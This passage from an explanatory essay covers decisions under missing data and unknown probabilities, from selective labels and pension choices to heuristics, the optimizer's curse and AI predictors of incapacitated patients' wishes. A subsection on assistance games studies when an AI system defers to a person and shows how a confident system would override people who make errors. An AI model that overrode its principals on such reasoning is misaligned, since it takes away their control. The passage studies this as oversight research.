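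Liu and colleagues describe a model that predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits, so that officials could send those with the longest expected claims to compulsory training and job services. It predicted better than earlier models, but the length of the predicted claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped the claimant.

### Selective labels

In the examples so far, a person's own choice determines which outcome gets recorded, but often someone else's decision does. For example, courts learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The same problem affects the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues.

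Child welfare agencies face the same difficulty. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that they learn whether a child goes into foster care only in the cases they decide to investigate. Medical researchers have called the problem verification bias since at least the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients with obvious symptoms, ill people without those symptoms are missing from the data. A model that relies on those symptoms will then seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

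The problem can also get worse over time. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models whose decisions determine which outcomes their developers see next, and warns against training only on accepted cases. A lender that refuses all self-employed applicants never learns that many of them would have repaid. A pension website has the same problem if it shows fund C only to people it expects to like that fund.

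Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants and a strict officer approves 80. An algorithm can reject the 10 applicants it ranks as riskiest among the lenient officer's 90. The lender already knows whether the other 80 repaid, so it can compare their repayment rate with that of the strict officer's 80. The comparison is fair only if both officers see similar applicants, and the lender still can't tell whether the 10 people the lenient officer refused would have repaid.

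In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem as a student, when he helped a company test whether machine learning could improve its small loans. He could use repayment records to check the model's decision when it rejected someone the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had refused, because no loan had been made.

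Suppose officers refuse 400 of 1,000 applicants and an AI system would accept 100 of those 400. If all 100 would have repaid, the officers made 100 mistakes that the system would have avoided. If all 100 would have defaulted, the system would have made 100 mistakes that the officers avoided. The difference between their error rates could therefore be anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. The other 900 applicants do not widen this range, because either their outcomes are known or both the officers and the system would refuse them.

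The officers may also know things that aren't in the records, such as how an applicant came across in person. In some such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted.

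A randomised trial can answer a narrower question exactly, as D’Amour explains in discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants between officers who see an AI recommendation and officers who don't:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without AI | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Officers with AI | 650 | 600 | 50 |

Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would have repaid a loan, but random assignment makes this number, N, about the same in both groups. Officers without AI wrongly refused N − 540 people, and officers with AI wrongly refused N − 600. So the recommendations prevented about 60 wrongful refusals and 10 bad loans, whatever N is. This assumes that a borrower's repayment doesn't depend on whether the officer used AI or on who else got a loan. For an AI system working alone, the trial can only narrow the range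 of possible results.

### What each remedy assumes

Researchers have several ways to deal with missing data. Applied to the 1,000 workers choosing between funds A and B, they can give quite different answers:

| Remedy | What it assumes | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation from all recorded choices | Missing workers choose like recorded ones | 60% |
| Reweighting by age | Missing workers choose like recorded ones of the same age | 52.5% |
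| Sensitivity analysis | The missing workers' rate is within 20 points of the recorded 60% | 52% to 68% |
| Checking 100 missing workers at random, of whom 20 chose A | The 100 differ from the other missing workers only by chance | About 44%, give or take 3 points |
| Asking all 400 missing workers, of whom 250 reply and 50 say A | Those who reply remember and tell the truth | 41% to 56% |
| Reporting the full range | Nothing about the missing workers | 36% to 76% |

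Imputation fills each gap with an estimate, often by copying the answer of a similar person. The completed file has no gaps, so people who use it later may not realise that 400 of the choices are estimates. Reweighting leaves the gaps unfilled and gives more weight to recorded people from groups with many missing members. Both methods usually assume that the data are missing at random.

Rubin argued that this assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more about each person. Manski replied that adding a fact can also make it false. For example, suppose 600 of the 1,000 workers chose A, and half of each fund's members belong to a union. Union members answer a survey only if they chose A, and other workers answer only if they chose B. The survey then records 300 choices of A and 200 of B, which gives the correct share of 60 per cent for A. But since all the union members who answered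 chose A and all the other workers who answered chose B, adjusting for union membership would wrongly lower the estimate to 50 per cent. This example is contrived, and extra facts often do help, but having thousands of facts about each person doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

Reweighting also fails when a group has no recorded outcomes. If a lender has always refused applicants under 21, reweighting can't show how they would have repaid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even if the decision-makers had no information beyond what was recorded. They suggest using cases in which experts consistently reach the same decision. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but it would preserve any mistake they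 all share.

Dominitz and Manski report that machine learning researchers mostly delete incomplete cases, fill in the missing values or reweight the data, and usually assume that data are missing at random. They say they found no published work in the field that uses weaker assumptions to obtain a range of possible answers, but Liu and colleagues describe several methods that do so in research on algorithmic decisions. More computing power can't recover information that was never in the data, as Dominitz and Manski point out. They doubt that current kinds of AI will be better than people at finding believable assumptions, but allow that a future system might be.

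Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer would change under different assumptions. It can also show the conditions under which a conclusion would fail. Most workers chose A only if more than 35 per cent of the missing ones did, since 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.5. The company can consider whether a rate below 35 per cent is plausible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting from the full range because it is the most credible answer, and notes that there are many options between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single figure. It is difficult to justify a particular limit, such as 20 points.

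Randomised collection adds new information, but it can be incomplete too. If researchers can trace only 60 of the 100 workers in the follow-up, and 12 of them chose A, the other 40 could have chosen either fund. A's share would be between about 41 and 57 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. Random trials can also show the results of options people would not otherwise have taken. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advice based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Such trials are expensive, though, and assigning people's pensions at random would be hard to justify.

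Asking people is the most direct way to learn their reasons, or whether they noticed fund C. But people who avoid leaving records may also avoid answering questions. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* explores whether AI estimates can help when answers are missing. Digital twins' guesses at missing answers might narrow the range, but only if they are informative about the people who don't answer. The Columbia twins tended to be less accurate for people with less education and income. If those people also answer less often, checking the twins only against people who did answer would make the twins look more reliable than they are.

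Reporting the full range avoids these assumptions, but it often doesn't answer the main question. The company can say that more than a third of its workers chose A, but not whether most did. The range is even less useful for predicting one person's choice. If Omar is among the missing workers and the company assumes nothing about them, its records don't rule out either fund.

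## What should an adviser do when the probabilities are unknown?

The pension company with 400 missing records at least knew that every worker had chosen either A or B. An adviser looking thirty years ahead knows much less. No dataset shows how likely Omar's trade is to still exist when he is 60, and nobody has thought of some of the events that will affect his savings.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty." With risk, people can calculate the chances or learn them from experience. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty covers situations too unusual for this, such as the launch of a new kind of business. Here, probabilities are "unknown" when nobody can list all the outcomes or nobody can learn their chances from data. Johnson and colleagues say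 people need wisdom for intractable problems, and many of those problems have unknown probabilities.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known justification for expected utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if they had a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains that this framework requires a list of states, exactly one of which is true, and a list of acts, each of which leads to a definite outcome in each state.

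In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so these three acts have only six possible outcomes.

Savage called such a problem a small world, and he thought it ridiculous to apply his theory to anything much larger. He wrote that no one could plan even a picnic this way. He admitted that he had no rule for deciding when a problem is small enough, and left that to judgement and experience.

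Omar's earlier choice between a pension and an ordinary account was a small world because it had only two possible states, keeping his job or losing it. In a real year, he could also fall ill, inherit money or face a change in the tax rules. Even in the feasible sense, expected utility determines a definite informed choice, D*, only when someone can list the states and put a probability on each.

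### Why a simple rule can predict better

One response to poor knowledge is to use less of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that simple rules of thumb can predict more accurately than methods that use all the data, even when data and computing cost nothing. Their explanation extends the split between bias and scatter that accounts for Ruth's savings choices:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

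If we fit the same kind of model to many different samples, bias is the gap between the average of the fitted models and the truth, variance is how much the fitted models differ from one another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A flexible model has little bias because it can take almost any shape, but it also fits the chance patterns in each sample, so its variance is high.

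Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and tested them on other days. The more bends a curve could have, the better it fitted the 30 days, but a fairly simple curve with at most three bends predicted the other days best. In a second test, they invented the true temperature pattern, so they knew which curves could match it. A curve too simple to match the pattern still predicted better than one that could have matched it exactly but had far more bends than it needed.

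The rule they study most is take-the-best, which compares two things using one fact, or cue, at a time. In *One-Reason Decision Making* (2008), Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues use it to guess which of two American cities has a higher rate of homelessness. The rule starts with the cue that has most often been right, whether a city has rent control. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles and ignores everything else. If both cities had rent control, it would move to the next cue. The same cue wrongly puts New York above Chicago.

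*Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports how well this rule did on 20 prediction problems, from house prices to school drop-out rates. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

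Regression predicted the new data worst, although it had fitted the old data best. The differences are small, but they surprised decision theorists, who had guessed that take-the-best would fall 5 to 10 points behind regression. Take-the-best also beat a neural network and several other machine-learning methods at every sample size when guessing which of two cities is larger. It apparently gained from ignoring how cues overlap. When researchers made the rule account for the overlap, its accuracy fell to about the level of its rivals.

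Simple rules aren't always more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial problem in which take-the-best had no bias, and it was still less accurate than the version that considers overlap. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a complex Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, was up to three points more accurate than take-the-best on average across the 20 problems. In all these tests, the new cases came from the same dataset as the old ones. The tests therefore cover scarce data in a stable world, but an adviser planning thirty years ahead also has to worry about the world changing.

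### Splitting money equally

Investment is a harder test, because researchers can fit a model to past months and check it against later ones. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, finds the mix of assets with the best balance between average return and variability. For 25 assets, it needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations, all estimated from past prices. The naive alternative is to put an equal share of the money into each asset, which requires no estimates.

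DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), compared 14 optimising models with the equal split on seven sets of market data. None was consistently better than the equal split. They calculated that the basic model would need about 250 years of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

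*1/N*, a 2006 draft of the same paper, shows how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets each have a true average return of 8 per cent and the same variability, and their prices move almost perfectly together. The best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9 per cent instead of 8, the model treats the error as a real advantage and recommends putting 635 per cent of the money into the first asset and minus 535 per cent into the second. This means borrowing the second asset, selling it, and spending the proceeds on the first.

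According to the draft, optimising should win when the investor has a long record, there are few assets, and the best mix really is much better than the equal one. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. They used the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe rate by the variability of returns. They tested twelve strategies on six datasets, and the strategies beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin in 19 of the 72 comparisons, against 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti think more volatile markets explain the increase.

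Still, no strategy did best on every dataset. On American industries, the basic optimising model would have scored 0.55 with hindsight but scored 0.06 without it, compared with 0.22 for the equal split. Another strategy clearly beat the equal split on one set of American share portfolios, but lost money when the researchers added three more portfolios.

### Using all the data, but trusting it less

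Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), accept that simple rules often beat ordinary regression but deny that ignoring information is the best response. Their alternative is regularisation, which keeps all the data and limits how far the model can follow it. Ordinary regression chooses the weights w that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Ridge regression, a common regularised method, adds a penalty for large weights:

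minimise (sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on random variation in the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, a starting belief that the true weights are probably small. The larger θ is, the stronger that belief.

Parpart and colleagues changed the prior slightly to fix the direction of each cue in advance, as in Dawes's studies of equal weights. They proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to one another. Equal weighting is therefore one end of a scale with regression at the other. They proved a similar result for take-the-best. On the same 20 problems, a setting between the extremes beat equal weights every time, whatever the amount of training data.

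They also found that regression generally beat equal weights once the directions of the cues were fixed, so part of equal weighting's usual advantage must come from regression getting some directions wrong. More data can also remove a simple rule's advantage. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100.

These results show that a better middle setting exists, but an adviser still has to find it beforehand. Gelmini and Uberti's replication gives an idea of how hard that is. One of its strategies, shrinkage, pulls the estimated returns towards a common value. With ten years of data at a time, shrinkage beat the equal split significantly on two of the six datasets. When it could use all the data up to each date, it won on four, and its score on American industries rose from 0.07 to 0.40. So regularisation can beat the equal split, but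 in this test it needed a long record to do so reliably, and an adviser facing a new situation doesn't have one.

### The optimiser's curse

The portfolio model invested most heavily in the assets whose returns it had overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

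Suppose ten pension funds all have a true value of 0, meaning that none is better than average. An adviser estimates each fund's value with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so none is biased on its own. But the adviser recommends the fund with the highest estimate, which is usually the one with the luckiest error. On average, that fund's estimated value is 1.54, even though its true value is 0.

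The disappointment grows with the number of options. It averages 0.85 with three options (Smith and Winkler's example), about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000. A system that searches thousands of options for the best one is therefore likely to produce large disappointments. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are far apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the best. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of their simulated figures but did not change this pattern.

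The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average of comparable options before choosing:

corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here m is the average true value of such options, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard error of the estimate. In the first example the funds don't differ, so s is 0 and every corrected estimate is 0, which is their true value. If s is 1 instead, the fraction is one half. The highest of ten estimates would then average about 2.18, and the true value of the fund behind it would average about 1.09, which matches the formula.

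Shrinking lowers the adviser's expectations without changing the ranking when every estimate is equally precise, but it can change the recommendation when precision differs. Suppose funds have an average value of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A new fund is estimated at 10 with a standard error of 4, and an established one at 8 with a standard error of 1. The corrected estimates are 6 for the new fund and 7.4 for the established one, so the adviser should recommend the established fund.

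Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism", and the discipline comes from the prior, here the numbers m and s. An adviser can estimate both from the options themselves. If the options' estimates vary more than their standard errors would explain, the rest of the variation must come from real differences between the options. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this formally. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both rely on it.

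The method needs options similar enough to share a prior. If the new fund is of a kind nobody has sold before, the record of ordinary funds may be a poor guide to it. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 2, the corrected estimates would be 9.3 for the new fund and 8.0 for the established one, and the recommendation would switch to the new fund. The correction removes the curse when the prior is about right, but an adviser who doesn't know the probabilities may have no way to check that.

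### What the adviser can do

Suppose a rival buys Omar's firm, and nobody knows what it will do with the staff. The adviser's best guess is still a 20 per cent chance that Omar loses his job, but anything from 10 to 50 per cent seems possible. As before, 1,000 dollars in the pension is worth 100 to him if he keeps the job and 20 if he loses it. In the ordinary account, it is worth 80 if he keeps the job and 70 if he loses it. He can also hold the money until the new owner announces its plans, then pay it into the pension if his job is safe. He would miss some of his employer's contributions, so waiting is worth 86 if he keeps the job and 70 if he loses it.

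| Option | 10% chance of losing the job | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension now | 92 | 84 | 60 |
| Ordinary account | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Wait, then decide | 84.4 | 82.8 | 78 |

An adviser who maximises expected utility on the best guess recommends the pension, by 84 to 82.8. This uses the available evidence, but the lead is slim and depends on an estimate the adviser has little confidence in. The pension beats waiting only if the chance of losing the job is below about 22 per cent.

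Another policy is to choose an option that does tolerably in every case. Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for setting a level that is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. If Omar needs at least 70 points whatever the true chance is, waiting meets that requirement and the pension does not. The adviser could also compare how far each option might fall short of the best one, which is up to 18 points for the pension and 7.6 for waiting. Both tests favour waiting, but they depend on the range of probabilities the adviser considers, and an adviser who guarded against every imaginable disaster would never recommend investing.

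Like the cook's saucer, waiting keeps options open. Its value comes from what Omar can learn before he has to decide. If the new owner will say nothing for five years, Omar gives up the employer's money without learning anything.

When forecasting can't settle a decision, the adviser can also ask the person for facts that might. Omar doesn't know the chance of losing his job either, but he does know things that may make that chance irrelevant. Perhaps his sister would lend him money in an emergency, so the pension would be worth 60 rather than 20 if he lost his job. If the other values stay the same, the pension then beats waiting even at a 50 per cent chance of losing the job (80 to 78).

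If nothing Omar says settles the question, the adviser can give no recommendation and tell him that the answer depends on whether the risk is above or below 22 per cent. That is honest, and it lets Omar use anything he has heard at work. But if the employer pays the money into the pension unless Omar objects, giving no recommendation in effect leaves him with the pension.

### When deferring to the person is best

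Some AI researchers use assistance games to study the choice between acting and asking. In these mathematical models, a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know but learns about from what the person does. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, the system can act at once, do nothing, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow or stop it.

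Suppose an AI assistant could move some of Joan's savings to pay off her credit card. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would leave her 10 points better off and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off. Acting without asking her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The assistant could instead defer to Joan by asking her first. If she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, she will allow the payment when it is good for her and stop it when it isn't, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is never worse than acting if the person makes no mistakes and asking has no drawbacks. As in Good's theorem, this is because the decision can depend on information the system doesn't have.

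Now suppose Joan gives the wrong answer with probability r, in good cases and bad ones alike. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10r, which beats acting only if r is below 0.4. If the system is 90 per cent sure that she would benefit, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10r, so deferring is better only if Joan is wrong less than one time in ten. In this example, the system should defer only if Joan is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a system that is certain will override anyone who ever makes a mistake.

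Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for people who are rational within limits. To stay under such a person's supervision, the system must represent its uncertainty about what the person wants. A model that outputs only its best prediction, as many neural networks do, cannot detect when it should ask. So a choice predictor that outputs "4 per cent" for Joan is more dangerous than an equally accurate one that outputs "probably 4, but perhaps 9".

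Benavoli and colleagues also show that a system can mistake a person's difficulty in comparing options for incompetence. The people whose feedback trains language models usually can't reply that two answers are impossible to compare, so they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. If the system treats this inconsistency as error, it has a reason to defer less. If saving 4 and 9 per cent are on a par for Joan, the system would be most likely to overrule her on the question that only she can settle. The researchers therefore want systems that allow for incomplete preferences.

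Another proposal is for an AI system to give instructions to shut down absolute priority over its other goals, so that no expected gain can outweigh them. An adviser could treat a client's "stop" the same way. The client would then keep control even when the system was confident, but would sometimes stop it by mistake.

Deferring works in these models because Joan has information the system lacks about what she wants. She has no such advantage in predicting interest rates. When the probabilities are unknown, deferring leaves the choice to Joan but doesn't make it better informed.

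### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think the category of unknown probabilities is a mistake. Omar has to do something with his 1,000 dollars, and if he pays it into the pension now, he acts as though the chance of losing his job is below 22 per cent, whether or not he has a number in mind. On this view, an adviser who declines to state a probability still relies on one, but makes it harder to examine.

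A Bayesian adviser can also average over several possible probabilities instead of acting on a single best guess. If the adviser thinks 10, 20 and 50 per cent are equally likely to be the true chance, the average is about 27 per cent. At that figure, waiting scores 81.7 and the pension 78.7, so an adviser using ordinary expected utility would recommend waiting, without any special rule for caution.

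A critic can object that nobody has grounds for giving the three figures equal weight, and that other weights would favour the pension. But the critic's range of 10 to 50 per cent is also a judgement, and matters just as much. Bayesians can add that a person with imprecise probabilities may refuse free evidence, a problem that using a single probability avoids.

A single probability does leave out how much evidence supports it. A coin that someone has tossed thousands of times and a coin of unknown weighting may both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. If each is then tossed once and lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50 per cent for the first coin but rises to 67 per cent for the second, assuming every weighting seemed equally likely at the start. A Bayesian adviser can represent this difference and should report it, because Omar can use it to judge whether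 new information is worth waiting for.

The reply works less well for outcomes that nobody has listed. An adviser can set aside 5 per cent for "something else", but to calculate expected utility, the adviser must also assign a value to each option in that case. Omar's adviser could reasonably guess that money within reach would help in more kinds of surprise than money locked in a pension, but couldn't work out from any record of past surprises how many points that advantage is worth.

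## What does predicting for patients who cannot speak show?

A doctor whose patient is unconscious cannot ask the patient for missing facts or leave the decision to them, as Omar's financial adviser can with him. Someone else has to decide whether to operate or switch off a ventilator, and in many countries that person has a duty to make the choice the patient would have made. Hospitals have therefore relied for decades on predictions of what patients would choose, usually made by relatives. Some researchers now want software to help the relatives or replace them.

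### Substituted judgement

Suppose many years from now Omar has severe brain damage from a stroke and catches pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably give him several comfortable years, but he would never recognise anyone again. His sister has to speak for him.

Under the substituted judgement standard, she should work out what Omar would decide if he were able to, and ask the doctors to do that. Under the best interests standard, she should choose what is best for his overall well-being. If Omar always said he would rather die than live like this, substituted judgement rules out the antibiotics. But someone considering his best interests could reasonably think the comfortable years were worth having.

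*AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), an interview from the Technical University of Munich, explains how treatment decisions are usually made for patients who cannot speak. Doctors first look for an advance directive, a document recording the patient's wishes for future treatment. If there isn't one, relatives or legal representatives try to establish what the patient would want. When an emergency leaves no time for that, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

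*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Software can help only with the factual question, which is itself ambiguous. The philosopher Schwan asks whether a system should predict the decision a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) choose the second. They argue that if someone refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs once that person is unconscious.

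This target is closer to the informed choice, D*, than to the actual choice, D, so someone again has to tell errors from wishes, for example by deciding that a fear of needles is an error but a dislike of hospitals is a wish.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a relative guessed correctly, so they test people who can still answer. In one test, people imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. They say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and a relative separately predicts their answer.

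Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies that used this method. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and the surrogates who would decide for them, and collected 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

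Relatives also tend to overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with those of their partners. More than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but they correctly predicted an average of 1.9 of their partner's answers to three questions about medical treatment.

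One common explanation is that relatives project their own wishes onto the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that relatives may instead understand the patient's wishes but differ from the patient in how much risk they will accept. Relatives could be even less accurate at a real bedside, where they are frightened, grieving and short of time.

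### From a simple rule to a personal model

Shalowitz and colleagues compared the relatives' predictions with those of a very crude rule. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule came from surveys of the American public. In one, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

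On the scenarios where both could be scored, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the relatives 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the relatives beat their usual 68 per cent. The comparison also left out health states on which public opinion was unknown. But the rule matched the relatives without any information about the individual patient. Either the relatives knew little that helped, or, like the bail judges, they made errors that cancelled out the benefit of knowing more.

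Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to want a treatment. For example, if 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the model would predict that a patient who fits that description would refuse them.

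Many people find this an uncomfortable way to decide whether a man lives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a personal version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and interviews, and use it to predict what the patient would want. In April 2026, they were still working on a prototype.

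### What the tests have found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, reports the first predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added more about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. All three models predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, and the best model averaged 70.6 per cent accuracy.

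Meier and colleagues studied 667 people from the same survey programme, of whom 63.3 per cent wanted CPR. If the share was similar in the larger sample, predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, and the best model would have added only about 7 percentage points. The model also predicted only whether people wanted CPR in their current state of health, which is a simpler question than most of those relatives face.

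Language models have predicted choices with similar accuracy. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, on 50 synthetic patients whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53 per cent after five examples and 64 per cent after ten, with little gain from more, but few patients will have left even ten such choices on record.

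Doctors also need to know how far to trust each prediction. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), a conference poster, offers early evidence from synthetic choices about kidney transplants. With five examples per patient, GPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time and reported an average confidence of about 79 per cent. Averages that match this closely can still hide poor calibration. A system that always reports 80 per cent confidence could be right in 95 of 100 easy cases and 65 of 100 hard ones, and doctors would then trust it too much in the hard cases, where they need help. The researchers say that calibration needs more work.

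Supporters of the P4 hope for much higher accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite the interview-based agents of Park and colleagues, and say that something like 85 per cent would be far better than most human surrogates. But that figure is normalised, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' raw 68 per cent. In the revised study, the interview-based agents' raw accuracy was 69 per cent. This removes much of the reason to expect a P4 to be far more accurate than relatives, though it doesn't show that a P4 would only match them, because the agents and the surrogates were tested on very different questions.

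A personal model may also reflect the patient less closely than it seems to. Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox worry that a fine-tuned model could revert to the views most common in its original training text. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the new data change the model. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gives this worry some support. It tested four language models on medical cases, with and without a statement of what mattered to the patient, such as avoiding burdensome treatment. The models' recommendations shifted only partly in line with the statements, and their leanings differed even without them. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on the patients' data, though, so a P4 might do better.

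### When the relative and the predictor disagree

Suppose relatives are right 68 per cent of the time and a predictor 71 per cent, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, we would expect:

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 483 | 227 |
| Predictor wrong | 197 | 93 |

The predictor and the family agree in 576 of every 1,000 cases and are right in 84 per cent of those, so agreement should be reassuring. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 54 per cent of the time. A hospital that always followed the predictor would get the choices of 30 more patients right in every 1,000 than one that always followed the family, but it would overrule 424 families.

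This is a better argument for giving relatives the prediction than for replacing them. A well-calibrated predictor could help more, because doctors could question the family's view only when the predictor was very confident. Agreement between Omar's sister and the software would mean less, though, if both assumed that nobody would want to live with severe brain damage.

### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

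Defenders of prediction argue that substituted judgement aims to treat patients as they would have wanted, so using a predictor that gets this right more often than relatives do would respect more patients' wishes. Critics answer that respecting someone involves responding to their reasons. A population model gives two women of the same age, religion and education the same prediction, even if one wants to live to see her grandchild born and the other fears being a burden.

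Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that relatives' low accuracy suggests they seldom understand the patient's reasons well. A P4 could also provide evidence. In an example they quote, it finds a 1990 email in which John writes that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. John's family can read the email and judge how much it matters.

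The first reply is sound when the prediction is correct, but knowing the patient's reasons can affect whether the prediction is correct. A mother who wanted every possible treatment while her children were small may feel differently once they have grown up. A model that learned only her earlier answer would miss this change, while a relative who knew her reason could foresee it.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personal predictors face a dilemma, and John's email shows how one could arise. Because he stated his wish outright, his family needs only a good search tool. If he had never written about illness, the model would have to guess from his other writing, using patterns it had learned from other people. That guess might be useful, but much the same objection would apply to it as to a population model.

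The objection about reasons has less force when a patient has no relatives and no advance directive. Without a prediction, the doctor may have to guess what a stranger would want, and that guess wouldn't rest on the patient's reasons either.

### Wishes that change with illness

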